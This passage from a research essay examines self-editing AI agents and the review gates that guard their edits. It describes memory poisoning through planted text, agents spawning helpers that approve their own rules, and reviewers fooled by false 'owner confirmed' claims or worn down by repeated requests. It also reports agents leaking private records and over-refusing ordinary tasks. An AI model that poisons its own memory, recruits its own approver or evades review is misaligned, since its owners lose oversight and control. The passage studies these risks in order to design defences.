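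Leaks became more frequent as the memory grew in all seven tested combinations of model and harness. With GPT-5.4, the rate levelled off at 10% on OpenClaw and reached 30% on SecLaw, a similar harness. No agent flagged a problem. However, a plain text search for the fake passwords found every counted leak, so an owner who knows what to search for can catch this type of harm without reading the memory.

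The same researchers tested office assistants with eight kinds of memory. On synthetic records from a medical practice and a university registrar, assistants that searched widely through old notes had violation rates of roughly 30% to 50% on test questions, while one that kept only recent exchanges often stayed between 10% and 20%. Typical failures included giving one patient details from another's record. Shuffling the order of the stored conversations did not remove the trend, which suggests that the amount and content of memory were the main cause.

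None of these percentages is a value of *p*, because Zhao and colleagues used harmful requests, and Al-Tawaha and colleagues chose many of their office questions after a trial run had already produced a violation. The researchers also supplied the routine conversations, so the agents did not write everything in their memories. The experiments do establish that a note can pass any reasonable check when reviewed on its own and still add to a risk that only appears later, in a different task.

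How the risk grows over time is less clear. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a survey, gives a hypothetical example in which each generation loses 1% of its safety compliance, which adds up to a loss of about 40% after 50 generations. In the runs that Zhao and colleagues measured, unsafe behaviour instead rose quickly and then mostly levelled off above its starting level, although safety declined further in their longest runs, of more than 800 steps. An owner who waits a month to check for drift may find that most of it happened in the first days.

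When Zhao and colleagues stored refusals as well as successes for GPT-4o, it carried out fewer harmful requests but also failed more ordinary ones, because it refused too often. If a bill-paying agent became this cautious, its owner would soon complain about all the questions, and her complaint could lead to a rule that lets the agent pay without asking.

### When self-edits help

Self-edits can also be useful. Bau Lab describes agents that lost their browser when their machine restarted, found the missing software, and wrote a start-up script to prevent the problem from recurring. Others set up an email service and wrote down how they did it. Such notes contain local facts that a model could not produce from its training, the same kind of content that made the expert skills valuable. An agent that records these facts can improve its files, though a later rewrite may lose them.

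*Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026) is the strongest challenge to the view that self-edits need task feedback. Its system, ELITE, lets a coding agent rewrite its own program over several generations without seeing how a new version performs on a task. The agent's success rate rose from 60.0% to 85.6% on 60 problems from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software repairs. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which tests its versions on tasks, reached 86.7% but took 8.8 times as long to evolve.

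In each generation, ELITE reads its current code, looks for specific limitations and proposes several improvements. It builds each one separately from the same parent version and discards any that fail fixed checks. It then compares the surviving programs, chooses mechanisms that fit together, and rebuilds them as a single new version. This version replaces the old one only if it passes stricter checks, including short trials of its main functions.

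ELITE has no task scores, but it uses ordinary scripts to check changes before accepting them. The scripts test whether the code compiles, whether the required interfaces are still there, and whether the change stayed within permitted limits. When Ren and colleagues removed the validity filtering, performance collapsed.

A program with a missing function stops working, but an instruction file with a missing safeguard still loads, so there is no equally simple way to detect the omission. The starting material also differed. ELITE began with an agent whose code had weaknesses that a model could recognise from general programming knowledge, while Guo and colleagues began with documents whose value lay largely in what the models did not know. This probably explains much of the difference between a gain of 26 points and a loss of 15, though no experiment has varied the two factors separately.

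Agents that get feedback on a skill can improve it, but they do so infrequently. *Rethinking Self-Evolving Agent Skills* (2026) covers 42 runs in which a model revised skills after seeing successful attempts, failed attempts or both. Only 55 of 388 revisions (14%) set a new best score on the validation tasks. All eleven versions that the procedure finally selected came from runs in which the model had seen failures. Many of the other revisions may have made no difference rather than done harm, but an agent that saved every revision would mostly save changes with no demonstrated benefit.

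| Study | What the agent rewrote | Information used to choose or check changes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | Expert skills | None | Down 14.6 points after 30 rounds |
| *Rethinking Self-Evolving Agent Skills* | Skills | Past attempts and validation scores | 14% of revisions set a new best |
| Ren and colleagues | Its own program | Fixed checks that the program works | 60.0% to 85.6% |
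| Darwin Gödel Machine | Its own program | Scores on coding tasks | 20% to 50% |

The rows cannot be ranked against each other because their tasks and models differ. In all three rows that report gains, a check other than the agent's opinion of its own edit could reject a change. The scores measure only competence, so they do not show whether the improved agents would refuse the requests that Zhao and colleagues used.

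### Edits whose real author is an outsider

An agent that reads email, web pages or other agents' posts can copy a stranger's words into its own memory. The harness then records the agent as the author. In the next session, the text appears among the agent's own notes, so it no longer looks like a stranger's claim.

This can happen without bad intent. A courier's email might mention that its customers pay on receipt. The bill-paying agent summarises this as "Courier invoices are payable on receipt", and a month later treats the line as its owner's policy. In the census of agent files, 3.4% of projects' instruction sets share at least one paragraph word for word with the files of two or more other owners, and 1.6% contain a block that a software tool inserted. Most of this borrowed text is presumably harmless, but the owner and the agent may never have thought about it. MJ Rathbun's operator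 suspected something similar when the agent's persona file changed after the agent joined a social network for agents.

Researchers call it memory poisoning when a stranger deliberately plants such text. This changes the calculation behind free editing, because an average value of *p* describes mistakes that occur at some natural rate, while an attacker can choose the wording, try again after a failure, and aim for the most damaging result. An agent might make a thousand harmless edits based on its owner's messages, and one malicious email could still easily turn it against her. Evidence from benign use, including everything that Al-Tawaha and colleagues measured, cannot rule this out.

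A gate that replays recorded tasks may not stop a false note either, since a false statement about one supplier need not lower the score on any of those tasks. A record of where each note came from would help. The harness could label text derived from an outside source and keep the label when the agent summarises or moves the note. It could then require the owner's confirmation before such a note becomes a standing instruction. The harness has to apply the label, because an agent that has mistaken a stranger's claim for a fact will label it as a fact.

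### An experiment that would settle the question

Research still lacks a comparison between copies of the same agent that differ only in which self-edits persist. The copies would start with identical files and receive the same tasks for several weeks. One could never edit its files, a second could edit them freely, and a third would keep only the edits a gate approves. A fourth should reject edits at random, as often as the gate does. Without this fourth copy, a better result with the gate might only mean that agents do better with fewer rules.

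Every few days, the researchers would freeze each copy's files and test them on two sets of cases that no agent or gate had seen. The first set would measure ordinary competence. The second would contain harmful requests and chances to leak private information. It would also include harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, so that an agent could not score well by refusing everything. The tests should run on read-only copies, as Al-Tawaha and colleagues did, so that the test does not become part of the agent's memory.

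The copies would soon differ and propose different edits. To judge the same edits under both policies, the researchers would also have to test each proposed edit as it arises, using one frozen set of files with and without it. This would measure *p* directly, but only for edits with large effects. If scores vary by four points between runs, as GPT-5.6 Luna's did, reliably detecting a one-point drop would take about 250 full runs of the benchmark for each version. Smaller losses would show up only in the long comparison. If only one edit in fifty is harmful, the researchers would need to test about 150 edits to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful edit.

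If the freely editing copy kept up with the others on both sets, owners of similar agents could reasonably rely on undo. If it kept up on competence but did worse on safety, they would need a gate with its own safety cases, because ordinary task scores would not reveal the problem. If the random gate did as well as the real one, limiting the number of rules would be less work than any review. The researchers should also leave the harmful edits in place in a simulated environment and record how long the agent's owner takes to notice them, since a bad payment rule may cost her one invoice if she spots it the same evening but thirty if she finds it at the end of the month.

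## Whether reviewers are independent and attentive enough

A gate prevents harm only if its reviewer notices what the author of an edit missed. An author and an approver can be formally separate and still overlook the same danger if both are copies of one model, or if the approver is a person who clicks "approve" without reading the edit.

### What a second reviewer adds

Suppose two reviewers each miss a fraction *p* of harmful edits, and an edit gets through only if both miss it. If their misses are independent, *p*² of the harmful edits get through. If they tend to miss the same ones, the share is

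*p*² + *r* · *p*(1 − *p*),

where *r* is the correlation between their misses. The second term is the covariance, since a yes-or-no outcome with probability *p* has variance *p*(1 − *p*). With *p* = 0.2, 4% of harmful edits get through at *r* = 0 and 12% at *r* = 0.5. At *r* = 1 the figure is 20%, and the second reviewer adds nothing.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured this kind of correlation for nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the majority view of 100 human annotators counted as correct. Across 1,000 items, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. Two reviewers with *p* = 0.2 and that correlation would both miss about 10% of harmful edits.

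Adding more models helps little. By a standard formula, *n* judges with average correlation *r* carry as much information as *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones. Kohli's nine judges are equivalent to 2.18 independent ones, and adding more with the same average correlation could never raise that above 1/*r*, or about 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one. When all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time. Kohli estimates that items being hard for every model explains only 6.8% of the panel's shortfall.

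Choosing reviewers from different developers reduces the correlation between their errors but doesn't remove it. In a test on product data for online shops, judges' errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families (*SynthAVE*, 2026). At those correlations, if each reviewer misses 20% of harmful edits (*p* = 0.2), a pair from one family would let 12.5% through and a pair from different families 9.4%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models also share more of their errors, so an owner who picks two accurate reviewers may get a less independent pair.

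Individual pairs of models can differ widely from the average, however. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) scored four pairs on how often they gave the same wrong answer to hard science questions, and the scores ranged from 0.021 to 0.465. An owner could therefore choose a reviewer by how often it has been measured to share the authoring model's errors, rather than by which company made it.

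The voting rule also matters. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, less than the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%. A majority vote can override a lone reviewer's correct objection, whereas a rule requiring unanimous approval lets that objection block the change. However, some of the lone correct answers were probably lucky guesses, since 15 models were answering multiple-choice questions.

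All these tests used questions with fixed answers, and their correlations combine wrong approvals with wrong rejections. The correlation for wrong approvals of self-edits could be higher or lower.

### The same session, a new session or another developer's model

A harness can send an edit for review to the same model in the session that produced it, to the same model in a new session, or to a model from another developer.

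Early studies tested whether models prefer their own text. In 2024, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng linked GPT-4's preference for its own answers to its ability to recognise them. That same year, Wataoka and colleagues attributed the preference to familiarity because models gave higher scores to text they found predictable. The preference varies widely between models. On one set of questions in *UDA* (2025), some models overrated their own answers by up to 90% relative to other judges, while others underrated theirs by up to 38%.

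A reviewer of self-edits usually judges one text rather than comparing two. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, tested ten models in a situation closer to this. The models judged code repairs and other actions, which the researchers placed either in the model's own part of the conversation or in a user's message in a new session.

In one comparison, a working repair got a higher rating than a faulty one 99% of the time when the model rated them in a new session. The figure fell to 92% when the model rated its own repair in its next turn, and to 89% when it wrote and rated the repair in the same turn. The drop came mostly from higher ratings for faulty repairs. In another setting, the same effect made a model five times as likely to approve code that followed a planted malicious instruction. Longer reasoning did not reliably help, and telling a model in a new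 session that it had written the code made little difference.

In the code-rating test, the bias disappeared when the code came from another model, even if the conversation presented it as the reviewer's own. A developer who tests a self-reviewing agent on a fixed set of examples may therefore miss the bias.

Starting a new session of the agent is an easy remedy, but it is not enough for self-edits because OpenClaw would load AGENTS.md and MEMORY.md into that session. The reviewer would then read the line "The owner does not want to be asked about routine payments" before it saw the proposed rule. The harness should instead call the model without the agent's standing instructions and include those files only as material to inspect.

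*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared all three arrangements. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, then planted five errors in each in separate sessions. Every reviewer missed most of the 150 errors. On average, Claude found 28% in the original session and 27% in a new one, while OpenAI's GPT-5.4, given the same instructions as Claude in the new session, found 40%. It is unsurprising that the new session made no difference here, because Claude had not made the planted errors while writing, and Khullar and colleagues found the bias mainly when models judge what they have just produced.

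One new-session review by Claude and one review by GPT-5.4 together found 85 errors (56.7%), compared with 64 (42.7%) for two reviews by Claude. Both reviewers in the mixed pair missed the other 65 errors, which gives *r* ≈ 0.31, close to the figure for different families in *SynthAVE*. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did almost as well as the mixed pair, so much of the gain may have come from adding a better reviewer.

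The type of text also mattered. On a score that combines misses and false alarms, Claude in a new session did better than the outside models on code. On the tutorials, all six set-ups with an outside model did better than all four with Claude. Instruction files resemble tutorials more than code, so this favours an outside reviewer. But the evidence is thin because there were only ten tutorials. All the texts were in Korean, and Song's automatic scoring may have underrated reviews written in English, as many of Claude's were.

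*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates a reviewer's skill from its independence more cleanly by having two models review their own and each other's work. The models wrote solutions to 116 programming problems, and the reviewer could rewrite a solution but not run it. The table gives the share of final programs that passed the tests.

| Author | No review | Reviewed by Claude Opus 4.7 | Reviewed by GPT-5.5 |
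|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

Programs did better when Claude reviewed them, regardless of which model wrote them. If independence had mattered most, programs would have done better when reviewed by the model that didn't write them. When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's programs, it repaired three but broke thirteen. A reviewer that could only accept or reject programs could not have broken them, though it might have rejected some that worked.

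Reviewers' skill varies so widely that *p* = 0.2 may be optimistic. In *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 found 29% of the bugs in a set of code changes and Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 25%. On a different set of changes, *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) reports that the newer Claude Opus 5 named 71.9% of the bugs among its top five findings.

The five models in *Bigger Isn't Always Better* each found about 70% of the security bugs but only 13% to 25% of the logic bugs. The rule about known suppliers is more like a logic bug, because it doesn't match any familiar attack pattern.

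### When agents approve one another

A more basic objection, which Jing also cites, is that agents can approve one another's requests. Kovrr, a company that sells risk-management software, raises it in the blog post *Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) and adds that several agents with modest permissions can together do something none of them is permitted to do. For example, the bill-paying agent could start a helper and tell it to approve any rule that reduces interruptions. The record would list a separate author and approver, even though the author had set the approver's criteria.

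One safeguard is to give each agent a distinct identity that others can verify. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, warns that without cryptographic authentication between agents, a minor agent such as a web scanner could pose as the one in charge. Authentication alone would not expose a helper that the author started, because the helper really is a separate agent. An article from the publisher O'Reilly points out that logs may record one service calling another without recording that anyone authorised the delegation. The harness should therefore record who appointed each reviewer, and reject approvals from any agent that the author started or instructed.

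Another option is to keep the author from influencing the reviewer. The harness would choose the reviewer, set its criteria and give it the edit without the author's explanation. It should also hide earlier verdicts from the reviewer. Song describes a pilot from his earlier, unreviewed work in which later reviewers in a chain could see the earlier conclusions and just confirmed them.

The author can still influence the reviewer through the edit itself. In Jing's test of three models, one treated the words "please execute this" as authorisation and permitted every dangerous operation. A self-edit could likewise contain the sentence "The owner has confirmed this rule", which a reviewer could check only against messages supplied by the harness. Two copies of a model can also make the same mistake without communicating. Khullar and colleagues note that a model that judges its own work leniently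 can produce the effect of collusion without any intention to collude.

The remaining option is to use something other than a model as the final reviewer. Jing uses fixed rules, which give the same verdict on an action whichever model proposed it. However, Jing did not test collusion between agents. Fixed rules also cannot judge what a sentence means, so the final reviewer of an instruction would usually have to be a person.

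The objection holds for any system that only compares the author's name with the approver's. Verified identities and closed channels make it much harder for an agent to recruit its own approver, but they do nothing about errors that the two models share.

### How closely people look

Anthropic's users approve nearly every permission prompt, and its testers caught fewer dangerous commands as their sessions went on. But users reject 39% of the plans that the coding agent proposes, according to Hyrax, a website that reported on Anthropic's data. A plan covers a whole task and appears once, while permission prompts interrupt the work repeatedly. Plans probably also contain more to disagree with, so attention doesn't explain the whole difference.

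Poor approval prompts add to the problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents and files, and found that user review of actions was a factor in 105 of them. In 80, users had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files.

The best evidence on review of finished work comes from *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026). The study covers 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests on GitHub over seven months of 2025.

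| | First tenth of each person's reviews | Last tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Asked for changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

The reviewers whose approval rate rose most also tended to cut their comments most. The pull requests did not get smaller, and approval of human-written pull requests in the same repositories fell over roughly the same months. Yu and colleagues think the reviewers most likely became habituated, looking less closely after many uneventful approvals.

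Better code could also explain much of this, because good code needs fewer comments. All four main agents received updates during the period, and the researchers did not measure code quality. A reviewer's experience did predict approval better than the date did, which is some evidence against this explanation. But experienced reviewers may also have learned to give the agents clearer tasks. Even at the end of the period, most reviews did not result in approval, so these reviewers were still far more selective than users facing permission prompts.

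Users who approve fewer actions by hand do not always supervise less. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data showing that experienced Claude Code users turn on automatic approval more often but also interrupt the agent more often. Interrupting works when someone is watching the agent act, but a self-edit may have no visible effect until weeks later, when nobody is watching and an action such as a payment has already gone through.

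An agent could also mistake habitual approval for a preference. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver instead of growing trust. If the owner of the bill-paying agent approves twenty payments in a row on a busy afternoon, the agent might record her inattention as a standing instruction to stop asking her. A harness should not let agents infer permission from a run of approvals.

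### Why prose is harder to review than code

A reviewer can use software to list the parts of a program that call a changed function, but an instruction isn't confined to one part of an agent's work. If the bill-paying agent adds "Treat the owner's past decisions as precedent", the rule could affect payments, the tone of letters and which emails the agent deletes. Its effect also depends on past decisions that the reviewer may not have in front of her. She would have to imagine every task in which the model might apply the rule, and another model might apply it differently.

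Two contradictory instructions can stay in the same file for months without the visible failure that contradictory code often causes. The agent may follow one at one time and the other at another, depending on how the request is worded.

An instruction can also refer to text that the reviewer does not see. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* gives the example of a prompt to run a Python script, which looks routine but authorises whatever code the script contains. Approving the instruction "Follow the checklist in month-end.md" likewise authorises whatever steps that file contains.

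Omissions are even harder for reviewers to catch. In Song's experiment, reviewers found roughly a third to three fifths of the planted factual errors but only about a fifth or less of the omissions of necessary material. This is a serious weakness when reviewing rewritten skills, because the harm often comes from a deleted line. Comparing the new version with the old one would at least show the deletion.

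Measurements only partly support the idea that prose is generally harder to review than code. Claude in a new session scored 40.7% on code and 24.5% on tutorials in Song's experiment, but GPT-5.4 scored slightly higher on tutorials than on code. Neither result covers instructions that steer an agent, where a reviewer has to predict the agent's behaviour as well as find mistakes in the text.

### Remedies, tested and untested

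In *(No) Separation of Concerns*, Cheong, Gao and colleagues (2026) recommend keeping agents' pull requests small enough to review, pairing instructions in configuration files with checks, and recording who approved what. They derived this advice from 33 philosophy papers and did not test it. Small edits would help an owner trace a change in behaviour to one line, but even a line as short as "Treat the owner's past decisions as precedent" can apply widely.

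The evidence for adding a second reviewer is stronger. Song's mixed pair found more errors than two reviews by Claude, and *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* found that people and agents caught partly different bugs in real pull requests. A model and a person may therefore be a better pair than two models. The person should give a verdict before seeing the model's, since they might read less carefully after seeing "no problems found".

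Yu and colleagues propose rotating reviewers and taking a second look whenever someone has approved a long run of changes. They tested neither idea, and rotation isn't possible for a personal assistant whose only reviewer is its owner.

Reducing the number of requests is easier. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that letting agents act inside a sandbox without asking cut permission prompts by 84%. That figure doesn't measure whether people read the remaining prompts more carefully. For self-edits, a harness could collect the day's proposals into a single document, so that the owner reads them more like a plan. The edits would have to wait until evening, but she could see when three of them would shift the agent's behavior in a similar way.

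The most promising remedy is to show changed behaviour beside changed text. After a replay, the harness would show the owner only the recorded tasks on which the agent acted differently under the new rule:

| Changed text | Task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Pay invoices from known suppliers without asking" | Stationery order, usual supplier | Asked | Paid |
| Same rule | Courier used once, €340 | Asked | Paid |

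The second row shows the payment she would object to, so she would not have to predict anything from the sentence. Like replay, the display would miss any behaviour that the recorded tasks do not trigger.

None of the studies discussed here has tested this display on self-edits. The closest is *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), which tests a system that shows an approver the effect of an action and ties the approval to that effect. An agent could still wear down a simulated approver with repeated requests. This attack succeeded every time without a limit on requests, and 45% to 60% of the time with limits. The system also let through a memory note that the agent falsely claimed a user had asked for, because its policy allowed such notes without approval. EvoAgent and NanoClaw have the same gap.

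### Testing reviewers on known harmful edits

To compare reviewers, researchers need a single set of self-edits already known to be harmful or harmless. Agents should have written these edits during ordinary work, since models may judge their own fresh mistakes differently from planted ones. Researchers would determine whether each edit is harmful by running the edited agent many times in a simulated environment, not by asking another model. The set should include deleted safeguards, broad rules and text copied from strangers, as well as harmless edits that look alarming.

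In a test of reviewer independence, two models of similar skill would each write half of the edits. Each model would then review all the edits in new sessions, and would also review its own in the session where it wrote them. If each model caught more of the other's harmful edits than of its own, independence would be the likely reason. If one model caught more of the harmful edits in both halves, it would be the better reviewer.

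Every model should review each edit several times, because its verdict can change between runs. In Jing's test, five repetitions of the same case gave the same verdict only 49% to 71% of the time, depending on the model. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026) did not measure how much one model family's findings vary between runs, so it could not attribute differences between two families to the families themselves.

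With 200 harmful edits and *p* = 0.2, two reviewers would both miss about 8 if their misses were independent and about 24 at *r* = 0.5, a difference large enough to detect. The researchers would also have to count false alarms, because a reviewer could avoid misses by blocking every edit. Suppose 20 of 1,000 edits are harmful, and a reviewer catches 80% of those but wrongly blocks 10% of the rest. It would block 16 harmful edits and 98 harmless ones. An owner who had to settle each blocked edit would find the reviewer wrong about six times out of seven, and might soon start overruling it without reading the edits.

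Human reviewers need a different test schedule from models. If half the edits were harmful, participants would stay more alert than owners do in ordinary use. Forty people could each review 48 edits a day for ten working days, with one harmful edit in twenty. Each would see 24 harmful edits, half of them in the second week, so the researchers could measure whether attention declined. Half of the participants would see only the changed text, and the others would also see the changed behaviour. If those who saw the behaviour missed fewer harmful edits in the second week without blocking more harmless ones, the extra machine time for running both versions would be easy to justify.
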